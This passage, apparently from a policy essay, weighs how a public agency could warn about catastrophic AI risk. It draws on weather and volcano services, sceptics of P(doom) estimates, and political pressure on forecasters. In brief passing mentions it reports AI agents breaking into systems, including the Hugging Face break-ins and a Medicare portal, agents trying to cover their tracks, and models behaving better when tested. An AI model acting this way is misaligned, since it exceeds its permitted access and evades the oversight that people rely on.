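| Whom it answers to | Ministers | Parliament, through the law that creates it | Its own board, under a government department | Its chair and members; governments have a say in appointments |
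| How it sees unreleased models | Companies agree to show them | Companies have a legal duty to show them | Companies need a licence to train them | It does not; it relies on others' evidence |
| What it can do about a dangerous model | Tell a minister | Restrict or halt it, if parliament grants the power | Refuse a licence or order a shutdown | Describe the danger in its next report |
| How soon it can speak | Within a day to ministers; to the public when they agree | As soon as the law allows, but the law may take years to pass | The same, with no handover between tester and regulator | Yearly, with occasional updates |
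| Closest counterpart in natural hazards | Met Office | Dutch mines regulator, alongside KNMI | Environment Agency | European weather centre in Reading |
| Hardest objection | Companies or a foreign government can cut off access | Most developers are abroad | Companies may confide less in a body that can shut them down | It is slow, and agreement may leave out the worst case |

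## The case against official forecasts of AI catastrophe

All of these designs assume that experts can learn enough about a possible AI catastrophe to warn people. Sceptics doubt that, and in September 2026 they suddenly had a wide audience. Jacob Coxon, a departing Anthropic researcher, accused the company and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed in public and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that this estimate was "not unreasonable". Harford (2026) notes in *The problem with P(doom)* that Hinton also said nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

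Hubinger gave his 10% figure as a personal opinion on social media. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that most people who hear such a number from someone with his job title will take it for an expert estimate, although no field has a track record of predicting such events. The same figure from a government agency would carry even more authority. People would treat it like the Met Office's chance of rain, which is backed by thousands of earlier forecasts that anyone can check.

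### Probabilities without a past

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made this case most thoroughly. Their 2024 newsletter essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, starts from the principle that a state that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. If officials ban open-weight models because of a probability, they must be able to explain where it came from.

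An insurer can explain its estimate of a driver's risk by counting accidents among similar drivers. Nobody can count AI catastrophes, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the proposed substitutes, such as animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, are no guide to whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has caused a global disaster in human history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They also use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. There is no equivalent theory for AI, because the outcome depends on future inventions and on how governments respond to them.

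Forecasters must then rely on personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the more worried AI experts put the probability of extinction at least a hundred times higher than the less worried professional forecasters did.

A forecaster with no method to show might still point to a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no realistic record would be long enough. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, even for a one-in-a-million risk. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the second forecaster's habit affects only about one forecast in a hundred, and costs little even then. If ε is the 1 per cent floor, the average difference between their scores is roughly ε² under the logarithmic rule, a standard way of marking forecasts. Luck affects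 the scores far more than that, and averaging reduces luck only with the square root of the number of forecasts. To tell the two apart therefore takes something like

1 ÷ ε⁴ = 1 ÷ 0.01⁴ = 100 million forecasts

The task can be easier than the example suggests, because the example's two forecasters answer different questions, almost all about ordinary events. If both answered the same thousand or so questions, all about events with a true probability below 1 per cent, the results would usually reveal the exaggeration. A weather service could collect that many questions, but nobody has a thousand comparable questions with known answers about AI catastrophes, so the sceptics' conclusion still holds for AI.

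A poor definition can also make a forecast nearly useless. More than 1,300 forecasters on the website Metaculus together gave a 96 per cent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it told them almost nothing, because the question defined intelligence by marks in graduate exams. Forecasts of "loss of control" could have the same problem. This objection is easier to answer than the others, since an agency can define a catastrophe by deaths or money lost. Harford describes a project, involving the psychologist and forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, with questions about AI disasters that kill at least a thousand people.

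Even a well-defined number can mislead its users. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would have considered that figure about a thousand times too high for an optimist. Such differences matter under the cost-loss rule. If eight billion lives are at stake, a 1 per cent risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths and a 0.01 per cent risk to 800,000. Governments might reasonably make very different sacrifices in the two cases, but the sceptics say nobody can tell which case we are in.

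### What follows from not knowing

Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay in the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, pointed out that uncertainty about the risk weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restrictions on AI development were unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, but it is hard to see how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Englander asked for policies that would help if the danger is large, in addition to Narayanan and Kapoor's requirement that they help even if it is negligible.

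They answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a reasonable standard for a ban, but less obviously right for a warning, which forbids nothing. An AI body could leave binding orders to somebody else, as the hazard agencies do, though its warnings would still cause losses if investors or customers acted on them.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new safety institute because he did not know how worried to be. He calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation, because a large enough loss can make a tiny probability justify almost anything. But Gowers uses it to justify some research by mathematicians,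 which costs little, rather than a halt to AI.

An official body can mislead people even when it makes no forecast. When Mount Ontake in Japan erupted in September 2014, the Japan Meteorological Agency had it at the lowest alert level, which it labelled "normal". The eruption killed 58 people, and five more were never found. The agency later replaced the label with a reminder that the volcano is active. If an AI assessor reported regularly on cyber-attacks and never mentioned loss of control, many readers would assume that it had investigated loss of control and found nothing to worry about. The assessor would have to state plainly which dangers it could not assess.

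Astronomers have shown that an agency can publish a small, uncertain probability without discrediting itself. In early 2025 they gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth in 2032. The figure rose above 3 per cent, then fell almost to zero within weeks as they measured the orbit better. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute paper, Narayanan and Kapoor use YR4 in 2025 as their example of a "speculative" risk, one whose true value may be zero and which further research can settle. They put catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, in the same category. Yet the astronomers published their estimates while the risk was still speculative. They could do so because other astronomers could check their method and new observations were certain to improve the answer.

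### Whose expertise counts

Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, criticizes both the probabilities assigned to AI catastrophe and the scenarios behind them. He argued years ago that tiny probabilities of rare events in complex systems have no real basis, because nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes. His *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) is addressed to a blogger who puts the risk of extinction between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) quotes Pinker describing such odds as "moods with decimal points". In the letter, Pinker calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous" but accepts that AI has real dangers.

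In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) also makes fun of *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write in which an AI wipes out humanity in 2030. When it appeared in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for the arrival of human-level AI, though their median estimates were later. These views are consistent, because the most likely year can still be unlikely. But if a public body named a year, people would remember it and forget the median.

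Alexander (2026) replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* by examining Pinker's own forecasts. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger language models would stop failing at questions such as how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and add one. GPT-4 could answer them the following year, and in 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. This is good evidence that sceptics have underestimated AI's abilities, but it isn't enough to estimate the probability of catastrophe, which also depends on what AI systems try to do and whether anyone can stop them.

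Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks the argument over numbers misses the point. He complains that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, and that journalists assume the people who build the technology must know best. Knowing how to train a neural network does not make someone an expert on how a civilisation might end. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2026) says he has never seen a sophisticated account of how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting to kill people to killing everyone.

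But many experts outside the companies are worried too. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something comparably bad. Hinton left Google before he began campaigning, and Bengio was never on the staff of a major AI company. These experts' concern is a good reason to fund research, but their agreement does not measure the risk. People who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to become AI researchers.

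Much of this dispute is about human extinction, but catastrophic AI risk also includes far smaller disasters. A public body could agree with Marcus about extinction and still have to warn about a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

### How AI differs from a storm

Some sceptics would say that hazard agencies are the wrong model because people build AI and could stop. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has publicised a statement in which leaders of several laboratories asked the US government to help develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The developers' power to stop changes the lesson, but the comparison still holds because some natural-hazard scientists already study dangers that depend on a company's decisions. In Groningen, seismologists could estimate the earthquake risk for different levels of gas production. An AI assessor could likewise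 issue warnings about particular choices, such as releasing a certain model with certain safeguards.

The possibility of concealment weakens the comparison with natural hazards. According to the newsletter *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, OpenAI decided not to disclose an earlier incident that changes how outsiders understand the Hugging Face break-in. Even a company that discloses its incidents gets to explain them first. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that in July 2026 Anthropic attributed three break-ins by its models mainly to operational mistakes. In September, after finding a fourth, it put more emphasis on the models' recklessness. Unlike volcanoes, models may also behave better when they detect a test. Public health is a closer parallel. Chinese officials hid cases of SARS in 2003, and two years later governments changed the international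 rules so that the World Health Organization could act on unofficial reports.

Warnings also affect what developers do next. A reader of the 2024 essay observed that astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes, and that climate scientists can at least model a future without new policies. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable in order to sell them. This seriously weakens the case for a single official probability of doom, since it would be unclear how the forecaster assumed everybody would behave. It is less of a problem for a warning about one model, but that kind of warning may show attackers what the model can do. Security researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw before the public, and an AI body might have to do the same.

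Finally, companies and rival states stand to gain or lose from official forecasts. Marcus believes that a decade of doom talk has made the leading laboratories richer. Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) finds that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the attacks on people who give warnings. A government might welcome an alarming report about a foreign model and suppress one about its own. Hotel owners near restless volcanoes dislike warnings too. AI differs mostly in the scale of the interests involved, which makes protecting an agency from pressure more important for AI than for weather.

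### What the sceptics would do instead

Few of these sceptics want governments to ignore AI. Robbins remarks that Pinker and Alexander both want it regulated but not banned. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasts that people can check fairly soon, such as when AI will pass a given test or how it will affect jobs. AISI's estimate of how fast AI's cyber abilities are growing would probably qualify, because a few more months of results could contradict it. Narayanan and Kapoor also treat gathering evidence as a main goal of policy and want governments to monitor risks as they develop, according to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their paper.

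Their other priority is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues that keeping a dangerous capability out of circulation gains a few months at most, since open-weight models soon catch up. They would put the effort into screening orders for synthetic DNA, testing the computer security of schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying people who report flaws. They also want government to build early warning systems and pass information quickly to those who need to defend themselves. So they do not object to official warnings about specific threats that somebody can act on.

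The events of 2026 have changed Kapoor and Narayanan's views somewhat. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they call for urgent work on controlling agents. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) blames the laboratories' neglect of ordinary security on their preoccupation with a future machine god, and cites an OpenAI agent that broke into a Medicare portal.

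Kapoor and Narayanan still believe that problems will appear in small incidents before they cause large ones. They note that the Hugging Face agents were bad at covering their tracks and did little serious harm. If that pattern holds, a body that reports incidents promptly will give enough warning. Seismologists would be wary of relying on such a pattern, because many large earthquakes have no recognised foreshocks. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* similarly objects that AI's gradual effects so far do not prove it will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

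The Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* offers a possible compromise. It proposes five levels of severity for loss of control, with indicators of when policymakers should intervene. Volcanologists use alert levels in much the same way, and can raise one because of gas and tremors without stating the probability of an eruption. Sceptics could accept such a scale more easily than a percentage if each level depended on behaviour that testers had observed. Someone would still have to decide what the observations meant, as AISI's directors did in their letter to Burnham. A body confined to reporting incidents and test results could have sent him the same evidence, but he would have had to draw the conclusion himself.

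## Can a publicly funded agency stay independent of ministers and industry?

Whichever design a government chooses, it pays the assessor and usually appoints its head, so it can punish unwelcome findings. Governments commonly restrain themselves in five ways. They can give the head a fixed term, allow dismissal only for a stated cause such as misconduct, set the budget several years ahead, and let scientists publish without a politician's approval. They can also adopt scientific integrity rules, which forbid officials to change or suppress findings for political reasons. Three episodes at weather services since 2019 show how well these protections work under pressure and what happens without them.

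### The Alabama forecast

On 1 September 2019, as Hurricane Dorian moved towards Florida, President Trump tweeted that Alabama was among the states that would "most likely be hit (much) harder than anticipated". Worried residents contacted the National Weather Service's office in Birmingham, Alabama, and its forecasters tweeted that the state would "NOT see any impacts". The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NOAA's September 6, 2019, Statement About Hurricane Dorian Forecasts* (2020) found no evidence that the forecasters knew about the president's tweet. Dorian later came ashore in North Carolina.

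The forecasters' wording was slightly too strong. That morning's maps showed a 5 to 10 per cent chance of tropical-storm-force winds in a small corner of Alabama. But a computer draws those maps automatically, and they showed the same chance for Cuba, which the storm could have reached only by turning due south. The forecasters also knew that Alabama's chances had been falling. They usually wait for a 30 to 40 per cent chance before issuing even a watch, the step below a warning.

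On 4 September the president showed reporters a forecast map on which someone had extended the storm's path into Alabama with a black marker pen. The next day his acting chief of staff, Mick Mulvaney, emailed the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, asking for "a correction or an explanation or both" of the Birmingham tweet. Ross was travelling in Europe, and his department called Neil Jacobs, the acting head of NOAA, in the middle of the night.

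On the morning of 6 September, officials met at the Commerce Department to compile a timeline of events. They began drafting a public statement instead, and most of them later could not or would not say who had decided on one. David Dewhirst, a department official, typed it on an iPad and kept no earlier drafts. Jacobs and NOAA's communications director, Julie Roberts, wanted to leave out the criticism of Birmingham, but the department insisted on it. Roberts refused to put her name on the statement, so NOAA issued it unsigned that afternoon. The statement, written without asking the Birmingham forecasters for their views, accused their office of speaking "in absolute terms" that did not match the best forecasts.

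Jacobs told investigators that nobody had threatened to fire him. But he served "at the pleasure of the President", and he thought he could resign, could refuse and probably lose his job, or could stay and soften the statement. He stayed because he expected the department to publish something worse without him. The Office of Inspector General found no credible evidence of a direct threat, but considered it reasonable for Jacobs to infer one. A minister who can dismiss an official at will may therefore get him to comply without threatening to dismiss him.

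The day after the statement, the Weather Service's own leaders wrote to all their staff to defend the forecasts, without asking NOAA or the department for permission. By then so many people were calling about the affair that some local managers had turned off their mobile phones, which temporarily cut them off from emergency officials during a hurricane.

Four people filed complaints under NOAA's scientific integrity policy. The agency's integrity officer gave the investigation to an outside body, the National Academy of Public Administration. Its panel cleared NOAA of gagging its scientists but found that Jacobs and Roberts had broken the agency's code of ethics by failing to consult the forecasters whose work they were criticising and by issuing the statement under political pressure. The panel thought they had broken the code "intentionally, knowingly, or in reckless disregard" of it.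 Stephen Volz, who ran the agency's satellite division and had played no part in the affair, accepted every finding on NOAA's behalf in *Final Decision on Allegations of Scientific Misconduct* (Volz, 2020).

NOAA's policy applied only to its own staff, so the panel did not interview several people outside the agency who had been heavily involved, which left a large gap in the inquiry. Volz made ten recommendations, mostly about training, procedures and a new integrity policy for the Commerce Department, but did not recommend any penalties. *NOAA Leaders Clash Over Hurricane Dorian Scandal* (Thomas and Schwarber, 2020) reported that Jacobs denied any violation. He argued that the policy protected scientific research rather than tweets, and that the statement had not suppressed any findings. Craig McLean, the acting chief scientist and one of the complainants, thought the head of a scientific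 agency should "be prepared to walk away".

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) uses a test of accountability that requires outsiders to be able to see what officials did, make them justify it, and impose consequences. The integrity inquiry revealed what NOAA's leaders had done and made them justify it, but imposed no consequences. It did none of these things for the people who had put pressure on those leaders.

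The consequences fell mainly on other people. McLean lost his post as acting chief scientist in the autumn of 2020, after asking new political appointees to acknowledge the integrity policy. One of them had asked him "by what authority" he was writing, according to AlterNet's *Trump fires NOAA's chief scientist* (2020), drawing on New York Times reporting. Roberts had already moved to another part of the Commerce Department. Trump nominated Jacobs to lead NOAA permanently in 2020, without success, and again in 2025.

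In late July 2025, days before a Senate committee voted on Jacobs's nomination, NOAA put Volz on leave, along with Jeff Dillen, a lawyer who had worked with him on the inquiry. NOAA said that Dillen's performance was under review and that Volz's case was a separate matter (Freedman, *Two senior NOAA officials were just placed on leave*). Volz said he had "no idea" what the investigation into him was about (Cusick 2025, *NOAA satellite chief still doesn’t know why he’s on leave*). The timing looks bad but does not prove retaliation. The committee's senior Democrat supported Jacobs, and the Senate confirmed him in October, 51 to 47, in a single vote on 107 nominees (Frazin 2025, *‘Sharpiegate’ Meteorologist Confirmed As NOAA Chief*).

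### The fireworks in Budapest

Hungary's government planned what it called Europe's biggest firework display for the national day, 20 August 2022. More than 140,000 people had signed a petition against the expense. That morning the weather service forecast a 75 to 80 per cent chance of rain or downpours at 9 pm, and about seven hours before the show a government task force postponed it by a week. Central Budapest stayed dry that evening, but caution was reasonable, since a storm had killed several people at the same event in 2006.

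Leading European, American, German and French models had all predicted rain, according to Telex's *Hungary's top weather experts fired after wrong forecast on national holiday* (2022). A forecaster who gives a 75 to 80 per cent chance of rain should expect a dry evening once in every four or five forecasts. The pro-government press nevertheless attacked Hungary's weather service. On the Monday, the technology minister, László Palkovics, dismissed its president, Kornélia Radics, who had held the post since 2013, and her deputy, Gyula Horváth, who had returned that day from a three-week holiday. The ministry gave no explanation at first, according to Euronews' *Hungary sacks weather chiefs after wrong forecast stops Budapest fireworks display* (2022). The government later blamed incompetence.

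Sixteen of the service's department heads responded in public the next day. They said pressure from the task force, beginning on 19 August, had affected how they issued and communicated their forecasts, and that the task force had ignored the uncertainty in them. They asked for two independent reviews, one of the task force and one of the forecast, and for the government to reinstate their leaders in the meantime.

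Horváth was back at work by 1 October. He became chief adviser to the service's president, although the presidency was vacant, and did much the same job as before, according to Telex's *Hungary's top meteorologist, dismissed after canceled fireworks called back* (2022). Radics did not return, and her dismissal also ended her presidency of the European association of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). She joined the WMO's staff in 2023 and now leads its work in Europe, according to the WMO's *Kornélia Radics*. The government lost two experienced managers and then needed one of them back, which suggests it had not dismissed him for poor work.

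At the end of 2023 the government abolished the service by decree and gave its duties to a non-profit company, HungaroMet. The plan was older than the quarrel, which suggests that it did not begin as a second punishment. In a presentation about the new company, Papp (2024) dates the first proposal to May 2022, three months before the fireworks, and gives its aims as flexibility, lower costs and more revenue. The service still had little security, because the government could abolish it without a vote in parliament, even though it was more than 150 years old.

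### Staff cuts in the United States

From early 2025 the Trump administration reduced the Weather Service's staff by firing people and encouraging early retirement. The service lost about 600 employees, many of them meteorologists, according to a statement by the Democratic congresswoman Grace Meng that Econbrowser's *Unsettled Weather in the Midwest* reproduces. NOAA as a whole had lost more than 1,000 by July, Bloomberg Government's *Panel Approves Sharpiegate Climate Agency Chief Nomination* (2025) reported. The cuts were part of a much wider reduction in the federal workforce, and nobody had objected to a particular forecast.

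The clearest effects were on observation. Several offices launched fewer weather balloons, which measure temperature, humidity and pressure high in the atmosphere, and others launched them at unusual hours. Forecasters across a continent use these readings, so a gap in Wisconsin can spoil a forecast in Michigan. But a meteorologist at the Green Bay office told Bridge Michigan that it was too early to tell what the effect was. Air traffic control centres, where Weather Service staff advise the controllers, had 69 meteorologists in June 2025 against a target of 81, according to Flying's *FAA facing critical shortage of meteorologists*. The aviation authority planned to lower the target to 64. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had asked the authority to identify the risks and act urgently. According to the GAO, the authority had not done so by June 2026.

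It is much harder to show that the cuts caused deaths. When floods in central Texas killed more than 130 people in July 2025, local officials criticised the forecasts and many Democrats blamed the cuts. Former officials had warned for months that staff shortages would endanger people (AP, 2025). Yet the local office had extra forecasters on duty that night and issued flash flood warnings hours before the worst of the flooding. The meteorologist who worked with local emergency managers had taken early retirement in April, leaving the office's most important vacancy. This may have weakened communication between the office and the people who had to act on its forecasts, but nobody can say how many lives an experienced person in that post would have saved.

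By the spring of 2026 the administration was trying to undo part of the damage. *Storm Season Is Here and the National Weather Service Is Short-Handed* (Dance, Jones and Graff, 2026) reports that the service had hired more than 200 meteorologists and hydrologists in six months, and that Jacobs told Congress it had recently made offers to another 206 people. Recruits cannot immediately replace people who have spent twenty years learning how a particular valley floods. The Democratic congressman Amo (2026) still called the situation "a manufactured crisis" in a letter about weather balloons at the end of July.

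### Which protections held

Of the safeguards, the right to publish held up best. Nobody stopped the Birmingham office from tweeting or made it delete the tweet, and nobody changed the hurricane forecasts themselves. Weather forecasts go out several times a day under a routine that staff and the public know, so politicians rarely have time to interfere before publication. Hungary's forecasts also went out, but the department heads' account suggests that officials can influence a forecast's wording without stopping its publication.

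Job protections worked better for junior staff than for senior staff. Birmingham's forecasters were career civil servants and kept their jobs. Jacobs had no such protection, and in practice Radics didn't either. But in 2025 the administration first cut staff on probation, who have few rights against dismissal, so the cuts fell heavily on the newest people.

None of the three episodes properly tested whether a fixed term protects an agency's head, but a firing at an American statistical agency did. The commissioner of labor statistics serves a four-year term, which the law lets the president end early. Trump fired Erika McEntarfer about a year and a half into her term, in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report. A fixed term protects an official only if the law also restricts the reasons for dismissal.

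The integrity rules partly worked. They produced a credible public finding against the agency's acting head while the president who had appointed him was still in office. But they did not apply to the people who had exerted the pressure, and a president could later change them by executive order. In May 2025, Trump's order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* returned all agencies to the integrity policies of January 2021 until they wrote new ones. It also requires each agency to put a senior political appointee in charge of investigating violations. If that requirement had existed in 2019, one of the president's appointees would have overseen the inquiry into Jacobs.

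*A Not So Happy Anniversary* (Barbati-Dajches, 2026), a critique from the Union of Concerned Scientists, finds that NOAA's current policy is vague about who enforces it and does not explain what happens after a complaint. The Scientific Integrity Act, now before both houses of Congress, would put the protections into law, so a president could not remove them by order.

Multi-year funding would have been of limited help, because the Weather Service lost most of those 600 people while Congress was still funding their posts. Congress rejected most of the deep cut to NOAA's budget that the White House proposed for 2026, but the experienced staff had already left. A law guaranteeing a minimum number of forecasters would have addressed the problem more directly.

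### AISI and CAISI under the same tests

Because AISI has no statute, its directors have no fixed term and no legal right to publish. When the government renamed it in February 2025, the minister, Peter Kyle, announced the change at a conference in Munich and wrote to the responsible Commons committee ten days later. He told the committee that AISI would not work on bias or freedom of speech, that he had "instructed" it to lead the testing of models from any source, and that he had launched a team inside it to study criminal misuse. These choices may all have been sensible, but a minister could use the same kind of letter to end AISI's work on loss of control.

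AISI's staff can invoke the Civil Service Code, which has a basis in statute. It forbids officials to ignore inconvenient facts when they advise ministers, and they can complain to an independent commission. Like NOAA's policy, it is weak because it applies to officials and not to the ministers who might pressure them. It also gives officials no right to tell the public what they advised.

So far ministers have mostly treated AISI well, raising its budget and publicising its warning in 2026. This is good evidence that AISI has influence, but its independence may still be insecure. Viktor Orbán wrote to congratulate Hungary's weather service on its 150th anniversary in 2020, and two years later his government dismissed its leaders. AISI's independence will be harder to maintain when its findings threaten something ministers want, such as a large investment by a company whose model has done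 badly in its tests.

Britain already has a better model in the Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the official economic forecasts. By law, it has complete discretion over how it does its work, and the chancellor cannot appoint or remove its chair without the consent of a Commons committee. It must also publish forecasts at least twice a year. This duty protects its independence better than a right to publish would, because a missing forecast is obvious. AISI could publish test results on a similar schedule and hold back only details that would help an attacker.

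CAISI's rapid changes of leadership in 2026 and its informal line to the White House show that it is more exposed to political pressure. A fixed term would have given its director some standing, but only if there were also limits on dismissal and a clear line of command, because an agency's independence is hard to defend when it is unclear who runs it.

CAISI's integrity rules come from NIST, and they have also reverted to an older, vaguer version. Trump's 2025 order lets agencies rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only if the law requires it or the scenario is otherwise pertinent. Almost any scenario of AI catastrophe will seem highly unlikely to somebody, so an appointee who disliked a finding could use this clause against it, a problem that weather forecasters hardly face. The order also requires agencies to publish the data behind their most influential findings,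 which should favour openness. But agency heads can decide how far the order applies to national security work, which would probably include tests of whether a model could help make a bioweapon.

### Dependence on the companies

A weather service depends on private firms mainly for equipment and some data. NOAA's satellite division has argued for years about how much to buy from companies, and before he went on leave Volz was a prominent defender of satellites that the agency operates itself. But a company that sold observations to NOAA would have no reason to hide a hurricane. AI developers may have a reason to hide danger, because they own both the systems that pose the risk and the tools used to measure it.

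Because access is voluntary, a developer that dislikes a critical report can limit what AISI or CAISI learns about its next model without openly refusing to share it. It can supply the model late, or without the internal records that would make the tests informative, and blame a busy launch. Like Jacobs, the testers would have to guess what might happen if they gave offence, and they might soften a sentence without anyone asking them to.

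Governments have made independence harder by also seeking investment and services from the companies whose models they test. On the day it renamed AISI, the British government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Its agreement with OpenAI in July 2025 covered investment and public services as well as more sharing of technical information with AISI. Ministers who need a company as a supplier and investor may not welcome their own institute's complaints about it. Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, responded to the renaming by demanding safety evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships". Complete insulation would be hard while the companies control access to their models, but the government could at least negotiate testing separately from contracts.

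People also move between government and the AI companies. Jade Leung worked at OpenAI before AISI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute that became CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025. That same year Rishi Sunak, who had created AISI as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft and said he would give the money to charity. None of this shows that anyone changed a finding. Only a few hundred people know how to test the most capable models, so a public body that refused to hire from companies would have trouble finding staff. The greater danger is that testers will avoid annoying a company they hope to join. A waiting period before they can work for a developer they have assessed would reduce that risk, but it would make recruitment harder unless the government paid them while they waited.

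The most public dispute concerned a different agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which uses British public money to fund ambitious research, including work on AI safety. In 2026 its chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, accepted a senior post at Anthropic and planned to remain ARIA's chair. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, writing for the House of Commons science committee, objected in a letter to the AI minister. She described the job as a global lobbying role and called the conflict of interest "clear". She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to the arrangement, what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether any conflict would be too serious to resolve by having the chair withdraw from particular decisions.

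Recusal works when conflicts are occasional. The chair of a research funder with many AI projects would have to sit out many decisions, and would still help set the funder's strategy and choose the people who run it. The case matters for AI assessors because ARIA is an arm's-length body with much of the protection that AISI lacks. Parliament created it by statute, ministers cannot dissolve it for its first ten years, and it began with a budget of £800 million over several years. Those provisions protect it from politicians but don't stop its chair from working for a company. Parliament also exempted ARIA from freedom of information law, which makes it harder for outsiders to check how it handles such conflicts.

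Companies have begun letting outside evaluators work inside their offices, which solves part of the access problem. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. The following month, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently on agreed subjects, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

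Some redaction is necessary, since a report that explained exactly how to defeat a model's safeguards would do harm. Delay is a bigger problem, because a report published two months after a model's release can no longer influence the release, even if nothing is redacted. An evaluator can refuse OpenAI's request, but it may hesitate to do so if it wants the agreement renewed.

The comparison with bank examiners also overlooks their legal right to be in the bank, whereas these evaluators need the company's permission. Even legal power does not guarantee independence. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. He found that examiners had become too deferential to the banks where they worked. A public assessor with embedded staff would need to rotate them between companies and have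 their conclusions reviewed by people who had never met the developers. If it relied on private evaluators instead, it would need to see their reports before the company removed anything.

### How to recognise capture

An assessor has been captured if it has come to serve the companies it assesses, or the ministers who pay it, at the public's expense. Unequal treatment of similar cases would be better evidence of capture than friendly relations or a favourable report, neither of which is proof. A report may be favourable because the model is safe. But if an assessor took a month to publish good results and six months to publish bad ones, or described the same weakness as serious in a Chinese model and minor in an American one, the difference could not be due to the model itself.

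Another test is to compare a public body's findings with those of independent testers, such as university teams and private evaluators. The public body will sometimes miss a flaw that the others find, but if its errors nearly always favour the companies that give it early access, chance is an unlikely explanation. Researchers could also check whether testers who later joined a developer had judged that company more gently than their colleagues did.

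The most direct evidence of outside influence would be the changes between a draft and the published report. Investigators in the Dorian case could not trace these changes because Dewhirst had not saved the earlier versions and a NOAA employee had deleted relevant text messages. An AI assessor could keep every draft, record each change that a company or minister requested, and let a parliamentary committee or an auditor inspect the record in confidence. It could also publish how many changes they requested and how many it accepted, and it would need to explain why if it accepted nearly all of them.

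There is no strong public evidence that companies or ministers have captured AISI. It has published findings about weaknesses in leading models, and its directors' warning to the prime minister was inconvenient for developers. CAISI's silence is more worrying, though secrecy about dangerous capabilities could explain it just as well as political pressure. Members of Congress have already asked about the missing reports. They could find out which explanation is right by obtaining a list of the tests CAISI has completed, with the date of each, the developer's name and the official who decided not to publish.

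## Should the body that assesses the danger also say what to do?

Even an assessor that is safe from political pressure has to decide whether to only describe a danger, recommend what people should do, or give orders. Volcanologists have argued about this since the 1970s. A volcano may show ambiguous signs for weeks or months before it erupts or goes quiet again, and during that time somebody has to decide whether thousands of people should leave their homes.

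### The volcanologists' rule

Many volcanologists hold that scientists should state the hazard and civil authorities should order evacuations. Their professional body, the International Association of Volcanology and Chemistry of the Earth's Interior (IAVCEI), has published guidance on this twice. In 1999 a subcommittee led by Chris Newhall of the US Geological Survey dealt mainly with how scientists should treat one another in a crisis, advising them to share their data, settle their arguments inside the team and speak to the public with one voice. In 2016, a few years after Italy tried scientists over statements made before the L'Aquila earthquake, a task group led by Guido Giordano proposed that scientists estimate what the volcano might do and that the authorities, who have the legal mandate, decide how much risk people should bear.

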